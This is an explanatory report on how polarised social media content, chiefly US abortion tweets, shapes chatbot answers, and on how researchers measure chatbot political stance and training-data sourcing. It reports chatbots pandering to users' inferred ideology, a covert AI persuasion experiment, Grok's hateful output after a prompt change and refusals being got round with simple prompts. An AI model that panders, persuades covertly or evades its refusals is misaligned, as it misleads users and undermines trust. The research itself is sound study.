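# How polarised social media content shapes chatbot answers on contested political topics

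## What polarised online content is and how a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The model learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, including arguments on social media. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, and a search can return posts, comment threads, news reports and advocacy groups' pages. Online arguments can therefore reach an answer through the model's training or through search results.

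Polarised content is public text in which opposed camps state one-sided positions, often with hostility to each other. The abortion debate in the United States has produced a great deal of it. Researchers have also documented this debate unusually well, using social media posts and opinion surveys, which makes it a good test case for how much such text affects a chatbot's answers.

### One question, from training to reply

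When someone asks a chatbot "Should abortion be legal?", much of what shapes the reply happened months earlier, in pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The developer assembles a corpus, a collection of documents that can run to trillions of words. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in this text, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct one slightly more probable. This process repeats across the whole corpus.

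The model mostly retains patterns from the posts. For example, "my body" tends to precede "my choice", and people who write "unborn" tend to go on to different arguments from people who write "fetus". The model does not store the posts in a file it can look up, although it can reproduce some passages that recur often. It learns both camps' patterns, and the surrounding text largely determines which ones it produces. At this stage it is called a base model and is not yet an assistant. Given the abortion question, it might continue with more exam questions, or with the kind of furious reply such a question gets in a comment thread.

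Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot that answers questions. The developer trains it on example answers, then has people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and adjusts the chatbot towards the preferred kind. If the guidance for those judgements favours answers on abortion that set out both sides without choosing one, the finished chatbot will tend to answer that way. But post-training uses far less text than pretraining and adjusts what the model has already learned, so a model can stop volunteering a position and still use one side's vocabulary.

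When a conversation begins, the developer's software puts instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's words. Users seldom see these instructions, which may tell the model to stay neutral on political questions. A small edit to them can have large effects. In July 2025, Grok produced racist and antisemitic material after a change to its instructions permitted "politically incorrect" claims. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) cites this episode as an example of developers steering a model.

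If the chatbot can search the web, the next step may be retrieval. The model writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software pastes extracts from them into the model's input. The model itself doesn't change. An extract from a campaign site or a Reddit thread is more text for it to take into account, alongside the system prompt and the question. A chatbot might well skip retrieval for "Should abortion be legal?" but use it for "Is abortion legal in Indiana?", because the answer to the second question depends on current law.

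The user's wording also affects the answer. "Should abortion be legal?" is fairly neutral. Someone who asks whether the state should force women to give birth, or whether it should let doctors kill unborn babies, is using one side's language, and the model has learnt what usually follows that language. Earlier messages in the conversation can affect the answer in the same way. The model then writes its reply one fragment at a time, normally with some randomness in how it chooses each fragment, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. A reader who sees only the finished reply cannot tell which of these stages gave it a slant.

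### What the abortion argument looks like on Twitter

The fullest record of this kind of text is a collection of 57.5 million tweets about abortion, posted on Twitter (now X) in 2022. On 24 June that year, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion. A draft of the opinion had leaked at the start of May.

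For *Polarized Online Discourse on Abortion*, Rao, Chang and colleagues (2023) removed the retweets, replies and quotations from this collection, which left 3.5 million original tweets by 1.1 million users. They inferred some users' political leaning from the websites those users linked to, then trained a text classifier on those cases to label everyone else. They classified 79% of the users as liberal this way. They also searched the tweets for five frames. A frame is the main consideration in an argument, such as religion or women's health. They used separate software to flag tweets that expressed anger.

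| Frame | Share of liberal tweets | Share of conservative tweets | Liberal tweets in the frame that are angry | Conservative tweets in the frame that are angry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's health | 23% | 5% | 23% | 30% |
| Bodily autonomy | 16% | 8% | 29% | 34% |
| Fetal personhood | 4% | 16% | 51% | 45% |
| Religion | 3% | 11% | 56% | 41% |
| Exceptions to bans | 4% | 3% | 63% | 59% |

Each side was angrier about the issues associated with the other. Liberals wrote angrily about religion and fetal personhood more often than conservatives did, while conservatives were angrier about women's health and bodily autonomy. Across all the tweets, conservatives expressed somewhat more anger (50% of tweets against 44%), while liberals used slightly more obscenities. After the *Dobbs* ruling, the share of tweets with obscenities rose on both sides, from 3% to 11% among liberals and from 1% to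 6% among conservatives.

These percentages are averages of daily shares, so a quiet day counts as much as the day of the ruling. They also group people by political leaning, not by their stance on abortion. People can also use the same frame to make different arguments. Conservatives used the bodily-autonomy frame more after the leak, which Rao and colleagues link to a complaint that people now chanting "my body, my choice" were hypocrites because they had supported vaccine mandates. A model trained on these tweets would learn from uses of the slogan by both its supporters and people mocking it.

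*Gendered Divides in Online Discussions about Reproductive Rights* (Rao, Wang and Lerman, 2025) draws on the same collection, so it adds to the earlier findings but does not check them independently. The researchers kept almost 10 million tweets from 805,382 users whose gender they could guess from a name and whose US state they could infer from location data or a profile. This time a language model directly labelled each tweet's stance as for abortion rights, against them or neutral. Its labels matched human ones on 78% of test tweets, which is reasonable for estimating averages but not very reliable for classifying a single tweet.

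Women's tweets supported abortion rights more often than men's, by about 9 percentage points on average. The gap was wider in states with a higher Republican vote share (a correlation of 0.83), mainly because men's support fell more than women's. Men's tweets expressed more anger and disgust, while women's expressed more fear, sadness and optimism. Gender was still a minor factor next to ideology, whose coefficient was about twenty times as large in a regression that included both.

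### Who posts, and who gets seen

Millions of tweets are a poor substitute for an opinion poll, partly because people choose when to speak. Rao, Wang and Lerman compared users who were already tweeting about abortion before the leak with those who joined afterwards. Among women in conservative states, the newcomers were 3.5% more supportive of abortion rights than the women already tweeting. The balance of a debate can therefore change because different people have joined it.

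The most partisan people post the most about politics. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, analysed two waves of the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey of US citizens. The wider the gap between a respondent's feelings towards the two parties, the more often that person posted about politics on both Facebook and Twitter. Törnberg also estimated which party's voters produced these posts. On Twitter, Democrats led by about 45 percentage points in 2020, but Republicans had a modest lead by 2024. The estimates rely on people's own reports of how often they posted, though misreporting is unlikely to account for such a large swing. The abortion tweets date from between the two surveys, and a similar collection from 2024 might well lean the other way.

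A small number of accounts also writes a great deal of the text. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier analysis of Reddit over 18 months, in which 3.1% of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment. Those accounts produced 33% of all content on the site, toxic or not, partly because accounts that post more have more chances to post a severely toxic comment. The 3.1% also depends on a strict definition of toxicity, and under the loosest threshold that Lee and colleagues tried, the share of accounts rises to 33%. Volume is what matters for a training corpus, because a model trained on comments learns more from the accounts that wrote more of them.

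X's default feed uses an algorithm to select which posts people see, so it does not simply mirror what people post. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 4,965 American users in 2023, some of whom installed a browser extension that recorded the posts in their feeds. Compared with a chronological feed, the algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result using 1,120 accounts run by AI agents with fixed political personas in the weeks after the 2024 election. The algorithmic feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones.

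Why this happens is less clear. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) uses data from before the platform was renamed. The data are consistent with right-leaning accounts gaining visibility because they posted more agitating material or caught the owner's attention, not because of their politics as such. The feed also doesn't directly affect a chatbot's training, since a bulk copy of the site would include posts that almost nobody read. Visibility matters indirectly, through the replies, quotations and news coverage that a prominent post attracts.

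Surveys of the public look quite different. Hartig, Cerda and Kallo (2026), in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 US adults from January 2026, in which 60% wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 38% wanted it to be illegal in all or most. Counting independents who lean towards each party, 84% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans favoured legal abortion. Women favoured it more than men, by 64% to 55%. That gap happens to match the one in the tweets, though the survey percentages are shares of people and the tweet percentages are shares of posts.

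The tweets miss the middle of public opinion. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents chose one of the two "most cases" answers, and only about a third wanted abortion to be always legal or always illegal. A third said that two statements the camps treat as opposites both described their views at least somewhat well: that the decision should belong solely to the pregnant woman, and that an embryo is a person with rights. For people with views like these, the open question is in which cases abortion should be legal, which is the subject of the exceptions frame. This frame was the rarest of the five on Twitter, and the tweets that used it were the angriest on both sides. In Cohen's *Analyzing How Americans Debate Abortion*, an article from the University of Southern California, Rao says surveys find people more willing to cross party lines on exceptions.

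### Position, framing and factual claim

A chatbot's answer can take three things from polarised text: a position, a framing or a factual claim. A position is a stance on the stated question, such as "abortion should be legal" or "abortion should not be legal". Framing is the choice of what the question is about, and it shows in the vocabulary, the order of points and what is left out. A factual claim is something a reader could check, such as the claim that thirteen states banned nearly all abortions in March 2026, which comes from the list that Hartig and colleagues used.

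A single tweet, such as "Abortion is health care, and bans are closing clinics", can imply a position, frame abortion as medicine and assert that bans are closing clinics. A chatbot could pick up any one of these without the others. It might decline to take sides and get every fact right, but still describe abortion throughout as a medical service, or throughout as a matter of protecting the unborn, and people on the opposing side would notice immediately.

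An answer's position, factual claims and framing can go wrong in different ways and need different checks. Researchers can code a position as for, neutral or against. They can check claims against the record, which changes over time, so a July 2022 list of states with bans, repeated from an old post, would mislead a reader now. Framing is harder to assess, because an answer can be slanted without containing a sentence that anyone could mark as false or partisan.

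Such slant can still move readers. Shu and colleagues gave 1,912 Americans factually accurate summaries of a 1919 strike and a 1968 student protest. Those who read the default summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, against 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia's. This shift is small and may be even smaller in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on a universal basic income moved support by about 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert version had little effect largely because the subject seldom came up, an obstacle that doesn't apply when a user asks directly about a contested topic such as abortion.

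## Scoring the stance of a chatbot's answer

To show that polarised text has changed a chatbot's answers, researchers must first turn those answers into numbers. They usually ask the model a fixed set of questions, label the stance of each reply and average the labels. The result depends heavily on how they word the questions, whether they let the model decline to answer, and who or what labels the replies.

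### The stance score and refusals

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot "Should abortion be legal?" several times. Each answer gets a value v, which is +1 if the answer is for legal abortion, −1 if it is against and 0 if it is neutral. The stance score s is the average over n answers:

s = (1/n) Σ v

The score runs from −1, when every answer is against, to +1, when every answer is for.

Suppose a model gives six answers for, one neutral, one against and two refusals. If the researcher leaves the refusals out, s = (6 − 1)/8, or about 0.63. If the refusals count as 0, s = (6 − 1)/10 = 0.50, and the same model looks more neutral. Counting refusals as 0 multiplies the score by the share of questions the model answered, so the choice matters most for models that seldom answer. A model that supports legal abortion once and refuses nine times scores 1 if refusals are left out and 0.1 if they count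 as 0, and either score is of little use without the refusal rate.

In a test from October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 US races, three times per race. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat 97% of the time and xAI's Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) gives the counts behind those shares in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"). Each model gave 1,437 answers, including 313 refusals from GPT and 375 from Grok. When refusals are counted, the models still favoured opposite parties, but less strongly, with GPT naming a Democrat in 75% of all answers and Grok naming a Republican in 66%.

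An average score near zero is also ambiguous, because it can come from neutral answers or from opposed answers that cancel out. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took 883 political questions that people had asked ChatGPT and compared the original answers, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with answers from newer models. On balance, the original answers leaned liberal by 6.3 percentage points, and those of Grok 4.1 Fast by 7.1. But 81% of the original answers were neutral, compared with 66% of Grok's, and Grok gave about twice as many conservative answers.

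Liberal and conservative positions also cancel out across issues when researchers sum them into one political leaning for a model. Aldahoul and colleagues asked their models 46 questions from a large US election survey. Mistral Large gave liberal answers on abortion, healthcare and immigration, but strongly conservative ones on policing. Of the eight models they compared issue by issue, Claude was the most conservative on abortion. A model's overall leaning is therefore a poor guide to its stance on abortion. The cancelling is far from complete, though. Counting each model on each issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

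They also measured inconsistency by coding each answer as +1 or −1 and taking the variance. Models averaged 0.60, close to strong partisans (0.61), while the median voter scored 0.79. With only two codes, however, the variance depends only on the average, since it equals 1 minus the square of the average. A variance of 0.60 means that roughly 82% of the answers fell on one side. The measure can't distinguish a model that is conservative throughout one issue from a model whose conservative answers are scattered across all of them.

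### Questionnaires and forced choices

The quickest way to collect answers is a multiple-choice questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, has 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and none that is neutral. It places the respondent on an economic scale and a social one. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* applies this kind of quiz to chatbots. *Researchers* (2026), a University of Copenhagen news release, describes a study that used a Danish voting-advice questionnaire and found that all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties.

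A questionnaire gives every model the same items, costs little to run and allows direct comparison with human respondents. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on these grounds, and adds that different tests tend to place models on the same side. It concedes that the fixed format can't capture how a model reasons when it answers freely.

Many models don't pick an option on the Political Compass Test unless forced to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that ten of the twelve earlier studies using the test had forced a choice. They then gave the test to ten models without forcing a choice. Four of the models, including three versions of GPT, never chose a valid option, and the most compliant model failed to choose one for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 replies with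 no valid option, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were outright refusals. Forcing a choice turns these two-sided answers into "agree" or "disagree".

How researchers apply the pressure also matters. When Röttger and colleagues added "or I will lose my job" to the instruction, the Llama 2 models stopped complying, though they had complied with plainer instructions. One Mistral model gave a valid answer every time, with or without the threat.

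In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and the same Mistral model were told to take a clear stance in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved the other way on any statement. This would be consistent with a tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

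These models date from 2023 and are long out of use, but forced-choice tests are still disputed. Convovo told models to name one candidate and not to hedge. It asked its question through the API, the programming interface that developers use. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer the same question. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans and OpenAI chooses Democrats"), quotes OpenAI's objection that the test doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, who leads Convovo, replied that simple prompts could get round the refusals, and that the apps' recommendations then largely matched those from the API.

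A forced answer is evidence of which side a model picks under pressure, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary users will see that answer. Refusals also vary with the setup. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Convovo changed the search setting and the candidate information together, so it is unclear which change made Grok refuse.

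### Rewording and reversing the question

Testing a model with only one wording can mislead, even when the model answers willingly. Röttger and colleagues asked for the model's "view", "thoughts" or "perspective" on each of the 62 statements in the Political Compass test, changing only that word. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 statements. Its overall position stayed in the same quarter of the Political Compass, but moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

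Researchers can ask each question in several wordings and also in reverse. On abortion, they might ask whether the model agrees that abortion should be legal, and then whether it agrees that abortion should be illegal. A model that says yes to both gets +1 and −1, which average to 0, so a tendency to say yes isn't mistaken for support for abortion rights. But that 0 comes from contradictory answers, so a careful study reports how often the two answers conflict as well as the average.

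Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, did this with nine models and 24 issues, most of them international disputes. They asked three paraphrases of each question and took the majority stance, then compared it with the stance under other kinds of prompt. There were 216 combinations of model and issue:

| Change to the prompt | Combinations in which the stance changed |
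|---|---|
| Reversed question | 27 |
| Added argument for the opposite side | 45 |
| Added arguments for both sides | 37 |

They also tried prompts in other languages. In 118 of the 216 combinations, none of the changes altered the stance. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

The reversal figures are less reliable than they look. One pair of questions asks whether the Palestinians are entitled to their land and whether the Israelis are entitled to theirs, but a model could say yes to both without contradicting itself. Alali and colleagues ran each wording only once, at a fairly high randomness setting, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Running each wording several times would have shown how many of them were.

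Newer models may be steadier. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded their survey prompt, the models' answers agreed with the originals at about 0.7 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They treated refusal as a separate category, so a rewording that made a model refuse counted as a change. They call the positions robust, but a score of 0.7 still allows for a fair number of changed answers, and it covers only the 33 of 43 models that took a stance on at least half the questions under every wording. Several models stopped taking positions when the prompt told them to answer as a language model. Steadiness also isn't evidence of neutrality, since a model can give the same one-sided answer to every wording.

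### Open questions and judge models

People usually ask a chatbot for an explanation, an opinion or help with an essay, rather than survey questions, and the reply runs to several paragraphs. To study many such replies, researchers usually have a second language model, called a judge model, label each one.

A judge model scores stance well when the answer takes a clear side. The judge that Röttger and colleagues used matched human labels at least 99% of the time, but they had told the models being tested to agree or disagree plainly. Ordinary answers are harder to score. The three judges that Aldahoul and colleagues used on real ChatGPT questions had an average agreement of only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

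Judges can also err consistently in one direction. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19% of far-left content and 2% of far-right content. A judge with this bias would rate a chatbot as left-leaning even if its answers were balanced, and collecting more answers wouldn't correct the error.

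The prompts can themselves slant the answers being scored. A common way to write prompts is to insert the topic into a template such as "Write an essay about X". In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) compared templated prompts with prompts that a language model wrote to imitate real users. Both sets covered the same six topics, including climate change and immigration but not abortion, and both included versions meant to be neutral. Three judge models scored the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini from −2 to +2, where the sign shows which side the answer favours and 0 is neutral.

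For neutral requests for information about climate change, the templated prompts gave a score of −1.63, well towards the side that wants urgent action, while the model-written prompts gave −0.39. Across all 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the average distance from zero was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 with model-written prompts. Chalkidis attributes much of the gap to the phrases inserted into the templates. The climate template asked about "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which partly assumes a serious problem that needs a policy. A template about abortion would have a similar problem, because "fetus" and "unborn child" each suggest a side.

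Human raters found the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less so. Language models picked out the templated prompts even more sharply than people did. A chatbot might therefore recognise a test and answer differently, but the study did not examine this. Chalkidis left refusals out of the average, which made little difference because they were only 5% of the answers to templated prompts and 2% of the rest.

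The three judges agreed closely, though less so on the hedged answers that realistic prompts tend to produce. Chalkidis did not compare the judges' labels with human ones. The method also treats several kinds of answer as neutral, including those that cover both sides, decline to commit or are ambivalent, although a person asking about abortion would find these replies quite different.

### Ratings by human readers

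Another option is to ask people whether an answer looks slanted to them, as Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford University and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College did in 2025. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head and made 180,126 evaluations. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the researchers used 30 political questions, some suggested by respondents, and that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of them.

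Readers can respond to framing, which a for-or-against code ignores. Their ratings don't show whether an answer is accurate or why it came out as it did. A reader may see a true statement as partisan because one party repeats it more. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as favouring Democratic views, though each group would be expected to see a slant towards the other party if this effect alone explained the ratings. The researchers told Fox Business, in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were assessing how users perceive the models' default slant, whatever its causes.

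A short instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans. The researchers also found that language models are poor at predicting whether people will see an answer as biased, which is a good reason not to substitute a judge model for readers.

Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post based a test on this study in June 2026, using six newer models. OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both perspectives 93% of the time. Even Grok and Gab's Arya, which their makers present as conservative, leaned left more often than not.

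OpenAI's models also scored as the most slanted in 2025, and Google's as the most neutral, so that ordering has held up across a change of models. However, the Post looked only at short answers, which may leave out a second side that longer ones would include. Its result for Grok also seems inconsistent with Convovo's, in which Grok 4.7 mostly chose Republicans. But the tests were months apart, and a model can lean left on most policy questions and still name a Republican when pressed to choose a candidate.

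### Who is asking

Most of these tests use a blank account or the API, with no record of earlier conversations. With real users, ChatGPT can draw on past conversations through its memory feature. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports an audit run inside people's own accounts.

The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races in the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections. Participants first described their politics in a survey that the researchers never shared with ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent election questions from each person's account, asking each one twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours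 the Republican side). The researchers hid the memory setting from both models.

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the repeats were essential. An answer with memory and one without differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

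Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote gave a recommendation. CITP found no substantial difference in tone or sources, and suggests that the slant came from what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes a version from nine days earlier, in which answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. CITP describes its figures as preliminary.

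The audit compares each person's answers with and without memory, so it provides good evidence that memory caused the shift. The effect is small, and the questions were about candidates and the administration, so the size of the effect on answers about abortion is unknown. The audit may also understate total personalisation, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

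A user's politics can also come through in the conversation itself. *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models to play users with different politics, who discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety over several turns without stating their ideology. It reports consistent evidence that ChatGPT and Grok pandered to the ideology they inferred.

Chalkidis found a more lopsided pattern in single prompts. GPT-5.4 mini's answers moved clearly towards the views of users whose wording favoured immigration, but stayed much closer to neutral with users who wanted to restrict it. If the same is true for abortion, an audit that used only neutral wording would miss a difference in how the model treats the two sides.

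### What counts as neutral

All of these scores need a zero point, and researchers disagree about where to put it. Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the term "political bias" because bias means a departure from a true value, and nobody has established what that value is in politics. The US government has nonetheless called for AI to be free from ideological bias. Hall notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that this mandate doesn't yet come with guidance on how to define or measure it.

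There are three competing standards for judging a chatbot's stance: equal space for both sides, a match to public opinion and a match to the evidence. Suppose a chatbot answers "Should abortion be legal?" with 60 words of argument for abortion rights and 40 words against. It adds that thirteen states ban nearly all abortions. It takes no side, and its stance value is 0. The assessment under each standard follows, based on the January 2026 Pew survey and the list of state bans in Hartig and colleagues' report.

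| Standard | What the answer is compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50 words for each side | Tilts towards abortion rights by 20 points |
| Match to public opinion | 60% for legal abortion in all or most cases, 38% against | Close match, with a gap of 20 points against 22 in the survey |
| Match to evidence | The legal record | Number of bans correct for March 2026; no score for the moral arguments |

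A standard of equal space is easy to check, and neither side can complain of getting less. The usual objection is that it creates false balance. Chalkidis notes that giving two positions equal weight is itself a choice with consequences, and cites research on how the American press covered global warming. The standard also fits abortion poorly because it recognises only two sides, and many Americans favour legal abortion in some cases but not others.

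Matching public opinion would give those people more weight, but someone has to decide which public to match, since Democrats and Republicans differ widely on abortion. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same models looked fairly moderate compared with members of Congress and Supreme Court justices, but strikingly liberal compared with ordinary voters. Researchers could also use the political balance of a model's training data as the benchmark, which would measure how far its answers depart from that data rather than from public opinion.

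It is also unclear whether each answer should match public opinion, or only the average of many answers. A chatbot that argued for legal abortion to six users and against it to four would have a stance score of +0.2, very close to the survey's balance of +0.22, even though each user would have received a one-sided reply.

The evidence standard is the strongest of the three for factual claims. If the answer gave the wrong number of states, neither balance nor popular agreement would excuse the error. But Alali and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to fact-check a claim about what ought to happen. Medical statistics can inform a view about abortion law without settling whether a fetus has rights that the law should protect. An auditor can therefore check an answer's facts against the record, but still has to choose between equal space and public opinion as the standard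 for its moral arguments, and that choice is contested.

Personalisation also makes stance harder to score, because an answer that suits one user's politics may look slanted to another. Under US guidance, developers should not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall argues that companies should let users openly choose a model's political slant instead of quietly tailoring answers to them.

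## How posts and comments enter training data

To get posts and comments for pretraining, developers copy them from the open web, take them from forum archives, license them from platforms or, if they own a platform, use its data directly. Some of the largest corpora made from the open web are public, so researchers can check what is in them. Companies say much less about licensed and in-house data.

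### Where the posts come from

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of web pages. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), it supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb. Common Crawl's web crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves each page whole, so the comments below an article about an abortion ban can be saved along with it.

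These comments come mainly from blogs and other independent sites. Graf and colleagues found WordPress, a publishing program popular with bloggers and small publishers, on 85% of the pages that had comments. The big social platforms are harder to crawl. Facebook and X keep much of their content behind a login, and since July 2024 Reddit has told almost all crawlers not to access its site.

Reddit sets its rules for crawlers in robots.txt, a small file that lists what they may fetch, though crawlers can ignore it. According to a court filing described by Rijo (2026) in *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*, Reddit gives Google a version that allows crawling and gives everyone else one that forbids it. The filing comes from a company that Reddit is suing, but a consultancy found the same difference in July 2024 using one of Google's testing tools, and Microsoft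 confirmed that its search engine, Bing, had stopped crawling Reddit.

Archives hold much of what crawlers can no longer fetch. The best known is Pushshift, which collected Reddit posts and comments in bulk until Reddit cut off its access in 2023. The first version of Dolma, released in August 2023, took about 3% of its text from Pushshift. Pushshift's archive covers the arguments around the *Dobbs* ruling but little of what followed. A developer that relies on it will have a model that reflects Reddit discussion from 2022 much better than discussion from 2026.

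Developers that want newer posts can pay for them. Reddit had more than 22 billion posts and comments by late 2025, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that Reddit has licensed them to Google and OpenAI in deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The agreements let Google show Reddit content in search results and let both companies use it in their AI tools, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Users own what they write, but Reddit's user agreement gives the company a permanent licence that it can pass on to others. Someone who argued about abortion on Reddit in 2015 may have supplied training text without hearing of either deal.

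Google's 2024 agreement with Reddit, which pays Reddit $60 million a year, may not last. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site IT Home, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said that the contract was close to expiring and that Reddit was weighing whether to renew it. Reddit complains that people now read AI summaries instead of visiting the site. *Reddit's CEO Sure Seems Frustrated With Google's AI Overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying that "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit". Reddit announced no new licence with its results on 30 July, and its shares fell 21% the next day.

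X can supply posts to Grok without a licence. In July 2024 its users noticed a setting, switched on by default, that allowed xAI to train Grok on their public posts. xAI bought X in March 2025, and the following month Ireland's data protection regulator opened an inquiry into the use of European users' posts to train Grok. xAI has not published how much of Grok's training text comes from X, which posts it selects or whether popular posts count for more. Studies have found that X's feed promotes right-leaning posts, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the training data has the same slant. Any slant in Grok's answers could come from X posts, but it could also come from Grok's post-training or system prompt.

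Google and OpenAI leave similar gaps in what they disclose. The public knows that the Reddit licences exist and roughly what they cost and cover. It doesn't know which communities' posts went into which model, how many times the model was trained on them, or what filters the companies applied. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required makers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers the main datasets and web domains, but a list of domains doesn't show how much of the text concerned abortion or which side wrote it.

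### Reddit's lawsuits over scraping

Reddit is also suing companies it accuses of taking its content without a licence. Its two main cases are still at an early stage, and neither has resolved whether a developer may train a model on Reddit posts without permission.

Reddit sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, in a California state court in 2025, alleging that Anthropic's bots copied posts from the site for training. The suit makes five state-law claims, including breach of contract, but does not claim copyright infringement. Anthropic moved the case to a federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back in an order signed on 28 March 2026, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026).

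Whether copyright or contract law applies could affect the outcome. AI companies have had some success with fair use, which permits certain copying without the owner's consent, but it is a defence to copyright claims, not contract claims. Thompson's order says that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but the order decides only which court hears the case and relies on allegations that Anthropic has not yet had to answer.

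The other case, in New York, mostly concerns live search. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) names the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping businesses, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to get past Google's anti-bot system, copy extracts of Reddit posts from Google's results and put them in a database that Perplexity's chatbot uses to answer questions. On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the claims about bypassing that system to proceed, as reported in MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026). SerpApi responded on 28 August with antitrust counterclaims over the exclusive access Reddit gives Google.

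Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against the New York defendants because copyright law already covered them, while Thompson found that copyright law did not displace the same types of claim against Anthropic. The facts differ, since Anthropic allegedly took posts from Reddit itself and the New York defendants allegedly took them from Google. Still, the rulings don't yet give developers a clear rule on scraping.

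Engelmayer also gave weight to Reddit's delete button. Loeb & Loeb report that he found it helps people speak candidly about subjects such as fertility and trauma, and that the alleged scraping bypassed it. A personal account of an abortion is the sort of post that someone might later delete, but deleting it from Reddit doesn't remove copies that others have already made or change a model already trained on them.

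### From a saved page to training text

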